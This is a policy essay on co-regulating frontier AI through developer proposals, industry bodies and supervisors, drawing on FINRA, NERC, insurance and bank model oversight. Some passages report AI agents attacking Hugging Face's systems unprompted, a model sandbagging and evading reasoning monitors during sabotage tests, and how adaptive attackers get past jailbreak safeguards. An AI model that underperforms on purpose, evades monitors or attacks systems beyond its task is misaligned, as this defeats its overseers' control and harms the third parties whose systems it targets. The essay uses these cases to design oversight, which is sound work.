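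OpenAI said that criminals could use Astra to attack others and that Astra could attack systems without anyone asking it to. AI agents taking one of OpenAI's hacking tests had recently done this, compromising the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. For each risk, OpenAI described safeguards and gave a test result. In the misuse test, Astra refused 91.5 percent of a set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had refused 59 percent. To test for unauthorized attacks, OpenAI planted tempting targets near very hard tasks. Sol went after them in 56 percent of the tests and Astra in none.

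Astra went on sale on September 3, 27 days after the first warning and two days after the detailed account. OpenAI had said it would have government agencies and selected safety organizations test the model, but a 30-day government review would not have fit between the first warning and the sale.

The developer of the virus model would have to list the attackers it plans to defend against. Anthropic separates people with basic training who want to make a known weapon from well-funded teams that would use a model in place of one of the world's few hundred leading specialists. Filters and ordinary security may stop the first group, but the second calls for much stronger protection against theft. A company can therefore reduce its duties by leaving an attacker off the list. In May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter security standard, Anthropic excluded sophisticated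 insiders from the threats that standard had to withstand. It argued that biological misuse was more likely to come from many users sharing a jailbreak than from a stolen model. That is plausible, but the company needed no outside approval, and a proposal should mark such a change so that the supervisor sees it.

The safeguards are fairly standard. Anthropic lists separate AI filters that screen conversations, exemptions for trusted users such as vetted researchers, rewards for outsiders who report jailbreaks, and controls against theft. Specifying how well they must work is harder. OpenAI's staff must choose a measure and a pass mark for each safeguard, but the framework does not set the marks. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, objects that without a stated level of assurance the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

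### Three thousand tests without a failure

Suppose the developer of the virus model reports that in 3,000 independent tests of its safeguards, no tester got real help with making the virus. Safeguards that sometimes fail could also produce this result, so it doesn't prove that they always work.

If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of 3,000 successes in a row is (1 − *p*)^3000. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 percent, since any higher failure rate would make it smaller. Solving (1 − *p*)^3000 = 0.05 gives almost exactly 3/3,000, or 0.1 percent, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

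A rate of 0.1 percent allows up to about 1,000 successful attacks on the safeguards in a million attempts. The true number could be far lower, even zero, but these tests cannot show that. To lower the bound to one in a million, the developer would need about three million tests without a failure. Most people who got a dangerous answer from a successful attack would lack the materials or the patience to make a weapon, but if the weapon were a virus that spreads, one person who had both could be enough to start an outbreak.

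The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real attempts, that each is independent of the others, and that the failure rate stays fixed. Adaptive attackers, who change their methods as they learn what works, break these assumptions in several ways:

- They choose their prompts. Random testing can miss a rare weakness that a skilled attacker would look for first.
- They keep trying. At a failure rate of 0.1 percent per attempt, someone who makes 700 varied attempts has about an even chance of getting through.
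- They share what works. Suppose someone finds a general jailbreak after 10,000 attempts and posts it online, and it then works half the time. Of the remaining 990,000 attempts in the million, 495,000 succeed.

The developer's own tests may be less independent of one another than they look. If its 3,000 prompts were 30 rewordings of each of 100 ideas, and all the rewordings of each idea succeeded or failed together, the developer in effect ran 100 tests. The upper bound on the success rate would then be about 3 percent, or 30,000 successes in a million.

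More tests of the same kind would not help much. It would be better to have skilled people attack the finished system for weeks, with the same feedback a real attacker gets. The proposal should then report how skilled the testers were, how long they took to find a general jailbreak, and how long the company took to close it. For a later milestone, automated AI research, Anthropic plans to improve its in-house testers until they are better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its public reward program combined. The same condition would be useful for biology.

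This is why a worse result on hard prompts might be better evidence of safety than a perfect score on 3,000 easy ones. Astra let through 8.5 percent of the jailbreaks in OpenAI's set, 85 times the upper bound in the virus example. But OpenAI used prompts designed to defeat safeguards, and the figure measures only the model's own refusals, not the further filters behind them.

### The remaining risk and the conditions for stopping

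To describe the virus model's remaining risk honestly, the company would give the 0.1 percent bound for attempts like those in the tests, say that it has no reliable bound for adaptive attackers, and explain why it thinks it can catch and repair failures in time. Anthropic already promises to assess the remaining risk from each threat and explain why the benefits justify it. It also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the total because of rival models. A supervisor should require this of every developer, because each of five developers could truthfully argue that its release adds little while the five together create a serious danger.

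The developer should also explain how its safety case would change if one safeguard failed. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published when Astra went on sale, disclosed that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor. When testers told it to, Astra could deliberately underperform without detection, and it sometimes evaded the company's monitors while carrying out sabotage. Those monitors read the model's written reasoning and were one of the main protections against unauthorized actions. OpenAI had other evidence that Astra was less likely to misbehave, and it deserves credit for publishing these findings. But a supervisor would want to know how strong the case for release was without the monitors.

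Stopping conditions need the most precise wording, since the company will be under pressure to read them leniently. Under OpenAI's framework, when a model reaches the Critical level, the company must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold after the Hugging Face incident and the first Astra results. Smaller-scale training continued. OpenAI could say that it had not yet confirmed the Critical level, or that its new controls were the safeguards the rule required. A critic could say that the rule required all further development to stop. No outside authority had a say, so OpenAI's interpretation prevailed.

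An internal rule at the same company is a better model for writing a condition because it sets a clear deadline and a clear default. When OpenAI's monitors report a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

The virus model's developer could promise, for example, to switch off detailed biology answers for ordinary users if it cannot close a general jailbreak within 24 hours, and to withdraw the whole model if that fails. The partial step matters because a company will hesitate much longer before cutting off every customer. Withdrawing a model does nothing about stolen files, so security against theft has to be in place before the model reaches the milestone.

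### What the law already requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company sets capability thresholds, applies safeguards and reviews whether they are adequate before release. The company must also summarize its risk assessment when it releases a new frontier model. The law does not set a required level of safety for the model, and a company can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

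New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and requires much the same. The bill the legislature first passed would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to a milestone proposal. Signing it is voluntary, but it helps companies meet mandatory duties under the EU's AI Act. A developer that signs must send the EU's AI Office a report on each of its most capable models by the time the model goes on the market. The report must justify the remaining risk and name foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The AI Office can demand changes, but the developer does not need its approval to release the model.

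OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy SB 53 and the EU code. It covers harms of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident, whereas OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Yet the two upper biology tiers in the Governance Framework repeat the Preparedness Framework's thresholds almost word for word. The laws widened the harms that OpenAI has to consider but did not make it intervene at a lower level of model ability.

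ARI wrote in 2026 that no existing law or proposal required a developer's safety practices to address the risks adequately. Developers disagree about who should ensure that they do. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would legally require companies to explain why any remaining risk is appropriately managed, but would leave the decision to release with them. Anthropic's policy says it would probably be best for third parties to decide whether developers' safety arguments are adequate.

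### How the promises weakened

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic withdrew that commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. It now separates what it will do regardless of other developers from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations on its own. It cites the competitive pressure that Thomas describes, in which a careful developer that paused alone would leave the least careful developers to set the pace. Anthropic concedes that this has not yet happened.

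The old promise was less firm than it sounded, because a footnote in an earlier version of the policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor reached a dangerous threshold without adequate ones (Ayobami 2025, *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*). The new policy adds regular Risk Reports, which tell outsiders more than before, but its promises to delay are narrow. Anthropic commits to delay if it has a clear lead with a "highly capable" model, or if all competitors with such models have strong protections and its own are weaker. A model counts as "highly capable" if it reaches the threshold for automated AI research. If a model has crossed only a biology threshold, Anthropic promises to maintain its existing protections and says it would strongly consider pausing where necessary, but it does not commit to a pause.

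OpenAI changed its framework in April 2025. The earlier version graded models after OpenAI had added safeguards, so the change was smaller than Fortune (2025) made it sound. Fortune reported that OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model above "medium" risk and would now consider releasing "high" and even "critical" ones. A more serious retreat was a new clause that lets OpenAI reduce its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. To use the clause, OpenAI must confirm the facts, announce the change, judge that overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and stay more protective than the rival. OpenAI also moved political persuasion from the framework to its usage rules.

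Ayobami notes that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document that describes a model's abilities and limits, despite having committed to report such information publicly. In April 2026 the company tightened its Frontier Safety Framework, adding earlier warning levels and stronger security against misuse. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the update, welcomed both changes but found that the framework still relied on internal judgment with limited outside accountability.

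Some of these revisions were probably improvements. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, partly because it kept finding faults in its own definitions, and a supervisor should want companies to correct such faults. But the freedom to revise also let companies drop promises that had become inconvenient, and outsiders often cannot tell whether a revision corrects a fault or drops a promise. If a public authority had to approve each change, the company would at least have to defend it to an authority that could reject it.

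### One company's rules or everyone's

Braithwaite's case for letting each company write its own rules also applies to AI, because frontier developers differ in ways that affect safety. A company that runs its model on its own servers can watch for misuse and close accounts, but one that releases the model's weights can't, so it has to rely much more on keeping the dangerous ability out of the model. Anthropic's experience also supports his case, since it used to list the controls it would need at future levels of ability, found the lists too rigid, and now asks what a developer would have to argue.

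A company that writes its own rule can make it easy to satisfy. Ayobami gives the example of Meta, whose framework called for safeguards only once a model had all the abilities needed to carry out a threat, while OpenAI or Anthropic might act on partial signs. Two similar models could then get opposite verdicts. Clauses about competitors add to the problem by letting one company relax its safeguards because another's are weak. A common rule would remove that excuse among the companies it covered, but not when the rival was a foreign developer outside the rule. It would also answer Anthropic's stated objection to acting alone.

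Ayobami proposes defining each level of risk by concrete examples of what a model can do and fixing the consequences in advance. He compares this with the stress tests that American banks undergo. Before the 2008 crisis, banks designed their own scenarios for a bad economy. Afterwards the Federal Reserve set common scenarios, but banks could still use their own models to estimate the losses. The same division would suit AI. All developers would face common milestones, attack tests and limits on remaining risk, and each would be free to choose the safeguards that meet them.

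Most importantly, developers need to use the same tests. Otherwise, two companies could both truthfully report that their safeguards had never failed, even if one had tested far less thoroughly. Suppose a competitor of the virus model's developer ran only 500 tests, also without a failure. The upper bound on its failure rate would be 0.6 percent, or about 6,000 successes in a million attempts, which is six times the bound for the virus model. The competitor might also count an answer as a failure only if it contained a complete recipe.

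## How an industry body turns proposals into common rules

In the three-party design, the industry body decides how many tests the virus model's developer and its competitor must each run and what counts as a failure, so that both can follow the same rule. Thomas would have the body's full-time technical staff write the draft, with help from committees that include engineers on loan from the developers. A governing board would vote on the draft but not initiate rules itself. The public would comment, and the rule would bind developers once the supervisor approved it.

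The engineers on loan know the models best, but most will return to their employers. Thomas relies on permanent staff to be loyal to the body. Separating the tasks would also help. Borrowed engineers would explain how a test works and where it fails, while permanent staff would set the pass mark. Thomas would also have each developer appoint safety officers. These officers would form a committee with direct access to the board, so they could warn it of a new danger before any model reached a milestone.

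### FINRA's fast and slow tracks

Ideas for FINRA rules come from member firms, investors, FINRA's own staff and the SEC. FINRA says its staff research the idea, estimate its economic effects and usually take it to advisory committees, including separate ones for small and large firms. The board can then ask for public comment or send the rule straight to the SEC. FINRA has lengthened its default comment period from 45 to 60 days, and it often holds a second round if the proposal changes significantly. Once FINRA files the rule, the SEC publishes it and usually takes comments for another 21 days.

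The U.S. Code's *Registration, responsibilities, and oversight of self-regulatory organizations* sets the SEC's deadlines for deciding on a proposed rule. The agency has 45 days from publication to approve the rule, reject it or open formal proceedings, and it can extend this to 90 days. If it opens proceedings, it must decide within 180 days of publication, or 240 with an extension. If it misses the deadline, the rule counts as approved. This default would be dangerous if the rule were a weak AI safety rule.

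On the fast track, a change takes effect as soon as FINRA files it, and the SEC has 60 days to suspend it. The statute reserves this track for fees, internal administration, interpretations of existing rules and any other matters the SEC adds. The SEC can also put a rule into effect immediately when investors need protection.

If models reach a milestone every six months, as in the illustrative calendar, a 30-day review of the model leaves about 152 days before the next milestone. A 60-day comment period and a 45-day decision by the supervisor would use 105 of them, leaving 47 for the developer's proposal, the industry body's draft, and review by its committees and board. If the supervisor took the full 240 days to decide, comment and approval alone would last 300 days, and models would reach the next milestone long before the rule for the last one took effect.

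The fast track would easily fit the calendar, and Thomas would use it to update benchmarks and testing protocols. But new questions can make a test easier, so a routine update could lower the standard without anyone voting to lower it. To prevent this, the body could run the old and new questions on the same model and use the fast track only if the new set was at least as hard.

Even the slow track may get slower. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes that stock exchanges had wide discretion under the 1934 law that created the SEC, until Congress brought more of their rules under federal approval in 1975. It expects similar pressure on an AI body. The more power a private organization has over companies, the more review Congress and the courts will demand, and each review takes time.

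### How long grid standards take

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the reliability rules for the electricity grid, under the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). NERC started in 1968 as a council that relied on peer pressure. In August 2003 a blackout cut power to more than 50 million people, and investigators found that violations of the council's voluntary standards had contributed to it. Congress made the standards enforceable in 2005.

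*Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model* (First and Faugust, 2025) reports that NERC borrowed much of its design from the SEC's system. FERC took only eighteen months to write its own regulations, certify NERC and approve the first 83 standards. The industry had already been writing voluntary standards for decades, though, and an AI body would start with far less existing work to build on.

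Anyone can ask NERC for a new standard. If its standards committee accepts the request, a drafting team takes comments on the project's scope and then on the text. Ten groups with different interests, including power-line owners, generators, electricity users and regulators, then vote on the draft. If it passes, it goes to NERC's board and then to FERC. Under the U.S. Code, FERC can order NERC to propose a standard on a specific subject, but must send back any standard it disapproves.

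Some projects have taken less than a year, but others have taken several. NERC (2022) lists a project on how control-room staff communicate that ran from 2007 to 2014, and one on the grid's operating limits that ran from 2015 to 2021. The average time just to settle a project's scope rose from about four months for projects begun in 2016 to about nine months for those begun in 2019.

The worst delay concerned cold weather. After a freeze disrupted the grid in 2011, someone asked NERC for a standard, but NERC did not develop one until three more freezes had caused serious trouble. The last, in February 2021, left millions of Texans without power and killed more than 200 people. Agreeing on the project's scope took about a year, longer than the drafting, which took about eight months.

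NERC has been trying to develop standards faster since February 2022, when its board told staff to find ways to do so. Only 37.7 percent voted for the resulting changes in the first industry ballot, but a revised version passed with 97 percent and took effect in late 2023. NERC's *Compliance Filing of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation Regarding 2023 Revisions* (2025) found no significant reduction in the total time needed to develop a standard. The process got slower in one respect, as the standards committee chose the longer comment procedure for 83 percent of the requests that came recommended for the shorter one, up from about 19 percent before the changes.

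A task force then proposed a more thorough overhaul, which the board accepted in February 2026. Jessie Mitchell (2026), in *NERC’s MSPP Initiative Moves from Recommendation to Implementation*, reported that NERC was taking comments on the necessary rule changes until June 17. The board had asked for faster rule-writing more than four years earlier.

An AI body could avoid some of these problems because it would have perhaps a dozen members and, under Thomas's plan, its board would approve rules without an industry ballot. But with so few members, each would have more power to stall, so NERC's record still weakens the claim that industry drafting is naturally fast.

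NERC has moved quickly when FERC set a deadline. In March 2014, after gunmen damaged a California substation, FERC gave NERC 90 days to propose a standard on physical security. NERC filed one in May, and FERC approved it in November. But deadlines do not always produce agreement. NERC's *Request for Feedback* (2025) says that in 2024 the usual process twice failed to produce a consensus standard that FERC had ordered, one on cold weather and one on how solar plants, batteries and similar equipment ride out disturbances. The board finished both standards using a special power that it had held, unused, for over a decade. An AI body's board should have such a power from the start.

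NERC also has trouble getting people to take part. Membership of its ballot fell by 15 percent between 2017 and 2024, and the two groups for electricity users have long had too few members. Hospitals and public-health experts would also struggle to keep up with a new AI rule every few months. A right to comment would be of little use to them unless the industry body paid for some of their time.

### The Frontier Model Forum and antitrust law

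The closest thing to an AI industry body today is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. It publishes papers on safety testing and helps its members coordinate how they manage risk. In 2025 the members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying new capabilities. In an article for CEPA, Covino treats the Forum as groundwork for an AI version of NERC.

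The Forum resembles NERC before 2005, when NERC had the industry's experts but no power over its members. Thomas says the Forum lacks legal authority, compulsory membership and government oversight. It can recommend a test for virus-making ability, but it cannot make a member run the test or stop a member from releasing a model that fails. A developer that dislikes the recommendations can leave the Forum or never join.

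If the Forum tried to impose binding rules by private agreement, its members could face antitrust suits. American law forbids agreements among competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If five developers agreed not to sell any model that could guide a novice through making a virus until the model passed a common test, the agreement would keep products off the market, and a customer or an excluded competitor could sue for three times its losses. A court might uphold the agreement if it found that a common test helped the market work better. Safety alone would be a weak defense, because in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous structures.

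Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues that developers could save effort by sharing safety research on defenses, but that a government or private intermediary would have to handle the exchange to keep them from violating antitrust law.

Regulators have good reason to be suspicious when competitors agree on common rules. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the leading American carmakers of conspiring through their trade association to delay pollution controls. The companies settled without admitting wrongdoing. AI developers could use a safety committee to delay an expensive safeguard by agreeing that it was not ready, so that none of them had to pay for it.

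Congress can protect useful cooperation without permitting that kind of agreement. Thomas notes that FINRA sets standards for more than 3,000 competing brokers without antitrust liability because Congress established the arrangement by statute. An AI law could protect rules submitted to the supervisor for approval and the technical discussions needed to write them, provided the supervisor can read the minutes. It should not protect talks about prices or customers, or private promises to delay a product. Thomas suggests that, until Congress acts, the president could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement with antitrust protection.

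### One body or several

Brokers have to join FINRA, but a company that wants to sell shares to the public can choose among stock exchanges with different rules. Some proposals would give AI developers a similar choice.

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that government license several private regulators in each field. Companies would have to choose one but could switch, so the regulators would compete on cost and efficiency. Hadfield and Clark expect the competition to encourage new methods of regulation, including some that use AI.

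Ball builds on their idea but makes joining voluntary. A government commission would license private bodies, and each would publish its own safety standards and audit its members once a year. A certified developer could not be sued for harm caused by customers who misused its models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Ball argues that competition would stop rules from growing ever more complex and expensive, and would let specialized bodies serve open-weight developers or start-ups.

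A pending California bill, SB 813, was similar when Thomas reviewed it in April 2026. A state commission would set standards and license "independent verification organizations", which could grant liability benefits to the companies they verified. Thomas objects that developers would have no direct role in setting the standards, so their knowledge would go unused. But the commission could require developers to submit evidence and suggest tests without giving them a vote. The more serious problem is that joining is voluntary, so the least careful developer could stay out.

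The main argument against competing bodies is that companies will choose the most lenient one. In 2007, for example, Countrywide, then the largest mortgage lender in the United States, changed its legal form, which moved its supervision from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency to the Office of Thrift Supervision. The new supervisor depended on fees from the lenders it supervised. Countrywide came close to collapse within a year, and Congress later abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision. Lenient supervision was far from the only cause of Countrywide's troubles, but an agency that loses income when a company leaves has a reason to be lenient.

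Ball proposes collective punishment as a safeguard against lax private bodies. If a body negligently lets one member cause serious harm, the commission can revoke the body's license, and all its members lose their protection from lawsuits. Careful companies would therefore avoid lax bodies. Thomas replies that this pressure from members would be weak in the small, specialized bodies Ball also wants, because they would have few members to exert it.

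A further problem is that a commission would hesitate to remove legal protection from half the industry because of one company's failure, and Ball accepts that revocation is a crude tool. The threat of losing that protection also adds the least deterrence against the worst disasters, because no developer could pay for the damage from a pandemic, protected or not. Ball suggests that lawmakers could end the protection above a certain number of deaths or amount of damage, such as $500 million. That would remove an unjustified benefit, but the company would still be unable to pay.

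The Cato Institute would divide the work by type of danger. A private body for cybersecurity might answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and one for biology to the Department of Health and Human Services. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, would decide which models are covered and set a minimum standard for all the bodies. This would make it harder for developers to seek out a lenient regulator and give each body a supervisor that knows the subject. But filters and protection against theft guard against several dangers, so a developer could face conflicting rules for the same safeguard. No existing agency is an obvious choice to oversee the risk of models escaping their developers' control.

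Competition has one major advantage, because if a single body relies on a bad test, every developer will use it and all their models may have the same weakness. The best compromise is probably for one body to set the pass marks and several independent organizations to carry out the tests. Thomas objects to such arrangements because checking the testers' results means repeating their work. For attacks on safeguards, some repetition is useful, since a second team will often find a jailbreak that the first one missed. The body should assign the testers so that developers cannot choose the most lenient.

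### From one company's test to a rule for all

The virus model's developer would naturally propose the test it has already passed, in which 3,000 of its own prompts produced no real help. The body's staff would first define failure. The developer counted only complete recipes as failures, but a novice who already has most of a recipe may need only the missing step. The staff could therefore count any answer that gets a novice past a step where people without the model usually get stuck. They would then replace the developer's prompts with a secret set built from independent ideas.

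The committee's engineers could improve the pass mark. If the rule required 3,000 tests without a failure, a careful developer's system that fails only once in 10,000 attempts would still have about a 26 percent chance of being rejected. Requiring about 4,750 tests and allowing one failure would reduce that chance to about 8 percent, and the public would be just as well protected because the 0.1 percent bound on the failure rate would stay the same.

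Retakes are harder, because every member would want them. A system whose true failure rate is exactly 0.1 percent has about a 5 percent chance of passing either version of the test. If its developer could take the test ten times and report the best result, the chance of passing at least once would be 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 percent. The rule should allow a retake only after the developer has repaired its safeguards, require new prompts each time and make the developer report every attempt. No company on the committee has much reason to insist on these limits, so the staff, the board's independent members or outside commenters would have to.

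On other points the members would disagree:

- The company that made the proposal would want the rule to stay close to its own test, since its safeguards already pass.
- The competitor would want fewer tests or more time, because it has run only 500.
- A developer of open-weight models would oppose a duty to close jailbreaks within 24 hours, because it cannot repair copies on other people's computers.
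- A company with many customers in drug research would want broad exemptions for vetted scientists.
- A developer that has not yet reached the milestone would worry that the leaders want an expensive test to slow it down.

The staff should not simply settle on a midpoint between the companies' positions. The open-weight developer's complaint is a good reason to let it meet the standard in another way, but not to accept more danger. The developer could, for example, show that skilled testers who can retrain the model still cannot get dangerous help from it. The competitor's lack of preparation might justify a later release for its model, but not an easier test.

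A timetable for the virus rule would have to be much tighter than either existing model usually achieves.

| Step | FINRA | NERC | Virus rule (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal and first draft | No fixed limit | About nine months to settle the scope alone, for projects begun in 2019 | 45 days |
| Public comment | 60 days by default, then usually 21 at the SEC | 30 days on the scope, then further rounds on the draft | 30 days |
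| Revision and vote | Board | Industry ballot, then board | 25 days, board only |
| Supervisor's decision | Up to 240 days after publication | FERC approves the standard or sends it back | 45 days |

The virus rule would take 145 days, leaving only a week to spare, and one difficult objection could use up that week. The developer should therefore have to follow its own proposal until the common rule is in place, after a quick check by the supervisor. Any other developer that reached the milestone should have to file and follow its own proposal. This would keep some of the speed of Braithwaite's model.

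When the board sends the common rule to the supervisor, it should attach the original proposal, the members' objections and every test result. If the developer first offered to close jailbreaks within 24 hours and the final rule allows a week, the supervisor can then ask who wanted the change and why.

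## How insurance and bank supervisors oversee models they did not write

The AI supervisor would have to judge that file with far fewer specialists than the developers who produced it. Co-regulation depends on the supervisor being able to do this. Under principles-based supervision, the supervisor sets the outcome it wants and the standard of reasoning it will accept, and leaves the technical methods to the company. Insurance and bank supervisors have worked roughly this way for decades. It has worked fairly well in insurance, as far as anyone can tell, and much less well in banking.

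### Prices and policy terms

American insurers answer mainly to the states. To raise its price for home insurance, an insurer starts with its past claims. Its actuaries adjust the claims for trends such as rising building costs, forecast next year's losses, and add expenses and a profit margin. The insurer files the new prices and the calculation with the state insurance department, whose own actuaries check whether the prices are excessive, too low to cover claims, or unfairly discriminatory. They send questions back and then accept or reject the filing. The insurer also files the wording of the policy, which the department checks for the coverage state law requires.

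Some states make the insurer wait for approval before charging the new price, while others let it start as soon as it files, or even before, and can object later. In many states that require approval, a filing takes effect if the department does nothing for a set period, often 30 or 60 days.

Small insurers do not have enough claims to price rare losses. Organizations such as the Insurance Services Office therefore pool claims from many companies and file estimates of future losses with the states. Each insurer adds its own expenses and profit to those estimates. An AI industry body could similarly pool records of failed safeguards.

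Past claims are a poor guide to future hurricane losses, so Florida has had to do more to oversee insurers' models. After Hurricane Andrew bankrupted several insurers in 1992, companies turned to private computer models that simulate thousands of storms. In 1995 the state set up a commission of actuaries, engineers, meteorologists and other specialists to review these models. The commission publishes standards, sends a team to inspect each model at the company that built it, and votes on whether insurers may use the model in their filings. Florida also paid a university-led team to build a public model, so the state has its own estimates to compare with the private ones.

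### The insurer's own assessment

A price filing covers one product, so states also require large insurers to assess whether the whole company could survive a bad year. This requirement, called an own risk and solvency assessment, generally applies to insurers that collect at least $500 million a year in premiums or belong to a group that collects at least $1 billion.

The insurer first describes how it manages risk. It then estimates how much it could lose from each major risk in normal and bad conditions, and judges whether it has enough capital for its business plan. Capital is the company's own money, which absorbs losses before customers suffer. The insurer repeats this at least once a year and whenever its risks change significantly. It sends a confidential summary to its main state regulator, which uses it to decide what to examine but does not approve it or prescribe a method.

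The European Union's *Directive 2009/138/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009), known as Solvency II, imposes a similar duty on insurers, who must redo the assessment without delay after a significant change in their risks. This resembles the duty to file a proposal at a capability milestone, except that the insurer decides whether the change is significant. Unless it had to be approved or published, such an assessment would add little to the risk reports some AI developers already write.

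### Approval of an insurer's model under Solvency II

Solvency II also has the closest parallel to the AI design. The European Union sets the same target for every insurer, which must hold enough capital to have a 99.5 percent chance of surviving the next year, or enough to withstand anything short of a 1-in-200-year loss. Most insurers calculate this capital with a standard formula, which sets common charges for risks such as storms and falling share prices. An insurer that thinks the formula fits its business badly can apply to use its own model.

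The supervisor then has six months to decide on a complete application. The insurer must show that its data are accurate and its statistics sound, although the law does not prescribe a method. The European Union also allows a different time period or measure of risk if policyholders get equivalent protection. The insurer must keep comparing the model's forecasts with what happened, and document the model well enough for an outsider to follow it. The supervisor can check the calibration by ordering the insurer to run the model on a benchmark portfolio, a fixed set of risks that the supervisor can give to several companies.

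The *Use test* in the rulebook of EIOPA, the EU insurance authority, also requires the insurer to show that the model plays an important role in running the company, including its decisions about risk and capital. An insurer would fail this test if it used one model to decide how many houses to cover on a flood plain and reported to its supervisor with another that predicted smaller losses. An insurer that relies on the reported model for its own decisions loses money when the model is wrong, so it has a reason to get the model right.

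An insurer must use the standard formula until the supervisor approves its model. If an approved model later stops meeting the tests, the insurer must submit a plan to repair it, and if the plan fails, the supervisor can require the insurer to use the formula again. Major changes to the model need new approval. Because the insurer can always fall back on the formula, the supervisor can reject a model it does not understand without having to prove it wrong or build a better one.

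Overseeing these models still takes a lot of expertise. The committee of European insurance supervisors, CEIOPS (2009), wrote 206 pages of advice on the tests for approving a model.

Nobody can yet say whether insurers' approved models are accurate. Solvency II took effect in 2016, and ten years is too short to test a forecast about the worst year in 200. An insurer whose true chance of failure was 1 in 50 a year, four times the 1-in-200 limit, would have about an 82 percent chance of surviving the decade. Banks' estimates of loan defaults are easier to test, because enough borrowers default each year to show whether the estimates were right.

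### What banks reported about themselves

In 2007 the international agreement Basel II began letting large banks use their own models to decide how much capital to hold against their loans. A bank would estimate the chance that each borrower would default, and it had to hold more capital if the estimate was higher. Banks needed approval from their supervisors before they could use the models this way.

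*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) examines 1,603 banks in Germany, 45 of which chose to use their own models. Those 45 banks made about half of the loans. Supervisors approved the models one loan portfolio at a time, and only after a bank had used a model internally for at least three years. For several years, therefore, the same bank's capital requirement depended on its own estimates for some loans but not for others.

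Many companies borrowed from two of these banks at once, one of which had moved its loan to its own model while the other was still waiting for approval. Both banks had to estimate the chance that the company would default within a year, so their estimates should have been about the same. The estimate was 22 to 29 percent lower at the bank where it determined the capital requirement than at the other bank.

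| Loans by the 45 banks, 2008–2012 | Capital depended on the bank's estimate | Capital did not depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated chance of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Share that defaulted | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

The most damaging evidence is that banks charged higher interest rates on the loans they had reported as safer, which suggests that they knew about the risk. The underestimates were also largest where they saved the most capital. In the quarter of loans with the lowest estimates, banks put the average chance of default at 0.06 percent, but the true rate was 0.53 percent. Banks needed about €1.90 of capital for every €100 of these loans that was unsecured, when the true default rate would have required €6.10. Banks that were short of capital gave lower estimates than other banks for the same company in the same year. Behn and his co-authors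 roughly estimate that accurate figures would have required €34.7 billion more capital, an increase of 76 percent.

The banks had real expertise, and their approved models were slightly better than the unapproved ones at predicting which borrowers would default. But the models' estimates of default risk were too low overall, and capital requirements depended on the level of those estimates. An AI developer could similarly have the best test for finding weak safeguards and still set the pass mark too low.

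Supervisors missed the problem for several reasons. They had hundreds of models to check and looked at them one at a time, so each review drew on little data. They could not see the interest rates. They would have easily noticed if banks had cut their estimates for existing loans after approval, but banks did not do this. The bias appeared mainly in loans made after the new rules began, so it could develop even when the supervisor had been right to approve the model.

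Behn and colleagues do not accuse the banks of fraud and cannot tell whether the banks had captured their supervisors. They also consider a more innocent explanation, that the bank whose model estimates the lowest risk for a company offers it the best terms and wins the loan. This may explain some of the gap, but it does not fit well with the higher interest rates.

American data support the same conclusion. Plosser and Santos's *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (2014) examines syndicated loans, in which several banks lend jointly to one borrower. It uses the risk estimates that 15 banks gave regulators for 14,870 such loans between 2010 and 2013, and compares each estimate with the median for the same loan. One bank's estimates averaged 25 percent below the median and another's 69 percent above it.

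The study found that banks with less capital reported less risk. Their estimates of the chance of default were up to one percentage point lower than those of banks with more capital, enough to change the capital needed for a typical loan by about a third. The gap was wider for private companies, which outsiders know less about. The study compares banks' estimates with one another, not with actual defaults, so it cannot show which bank was right. But the pattern also held within individual banks as their capital rose and fell, which is hard to explain as an honest difference in attitudes to risk. The published version, *Banks' incentives and inconsistent risk models*, also concludes that banks underreport risk.

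### Floors, inspections and the American retreat

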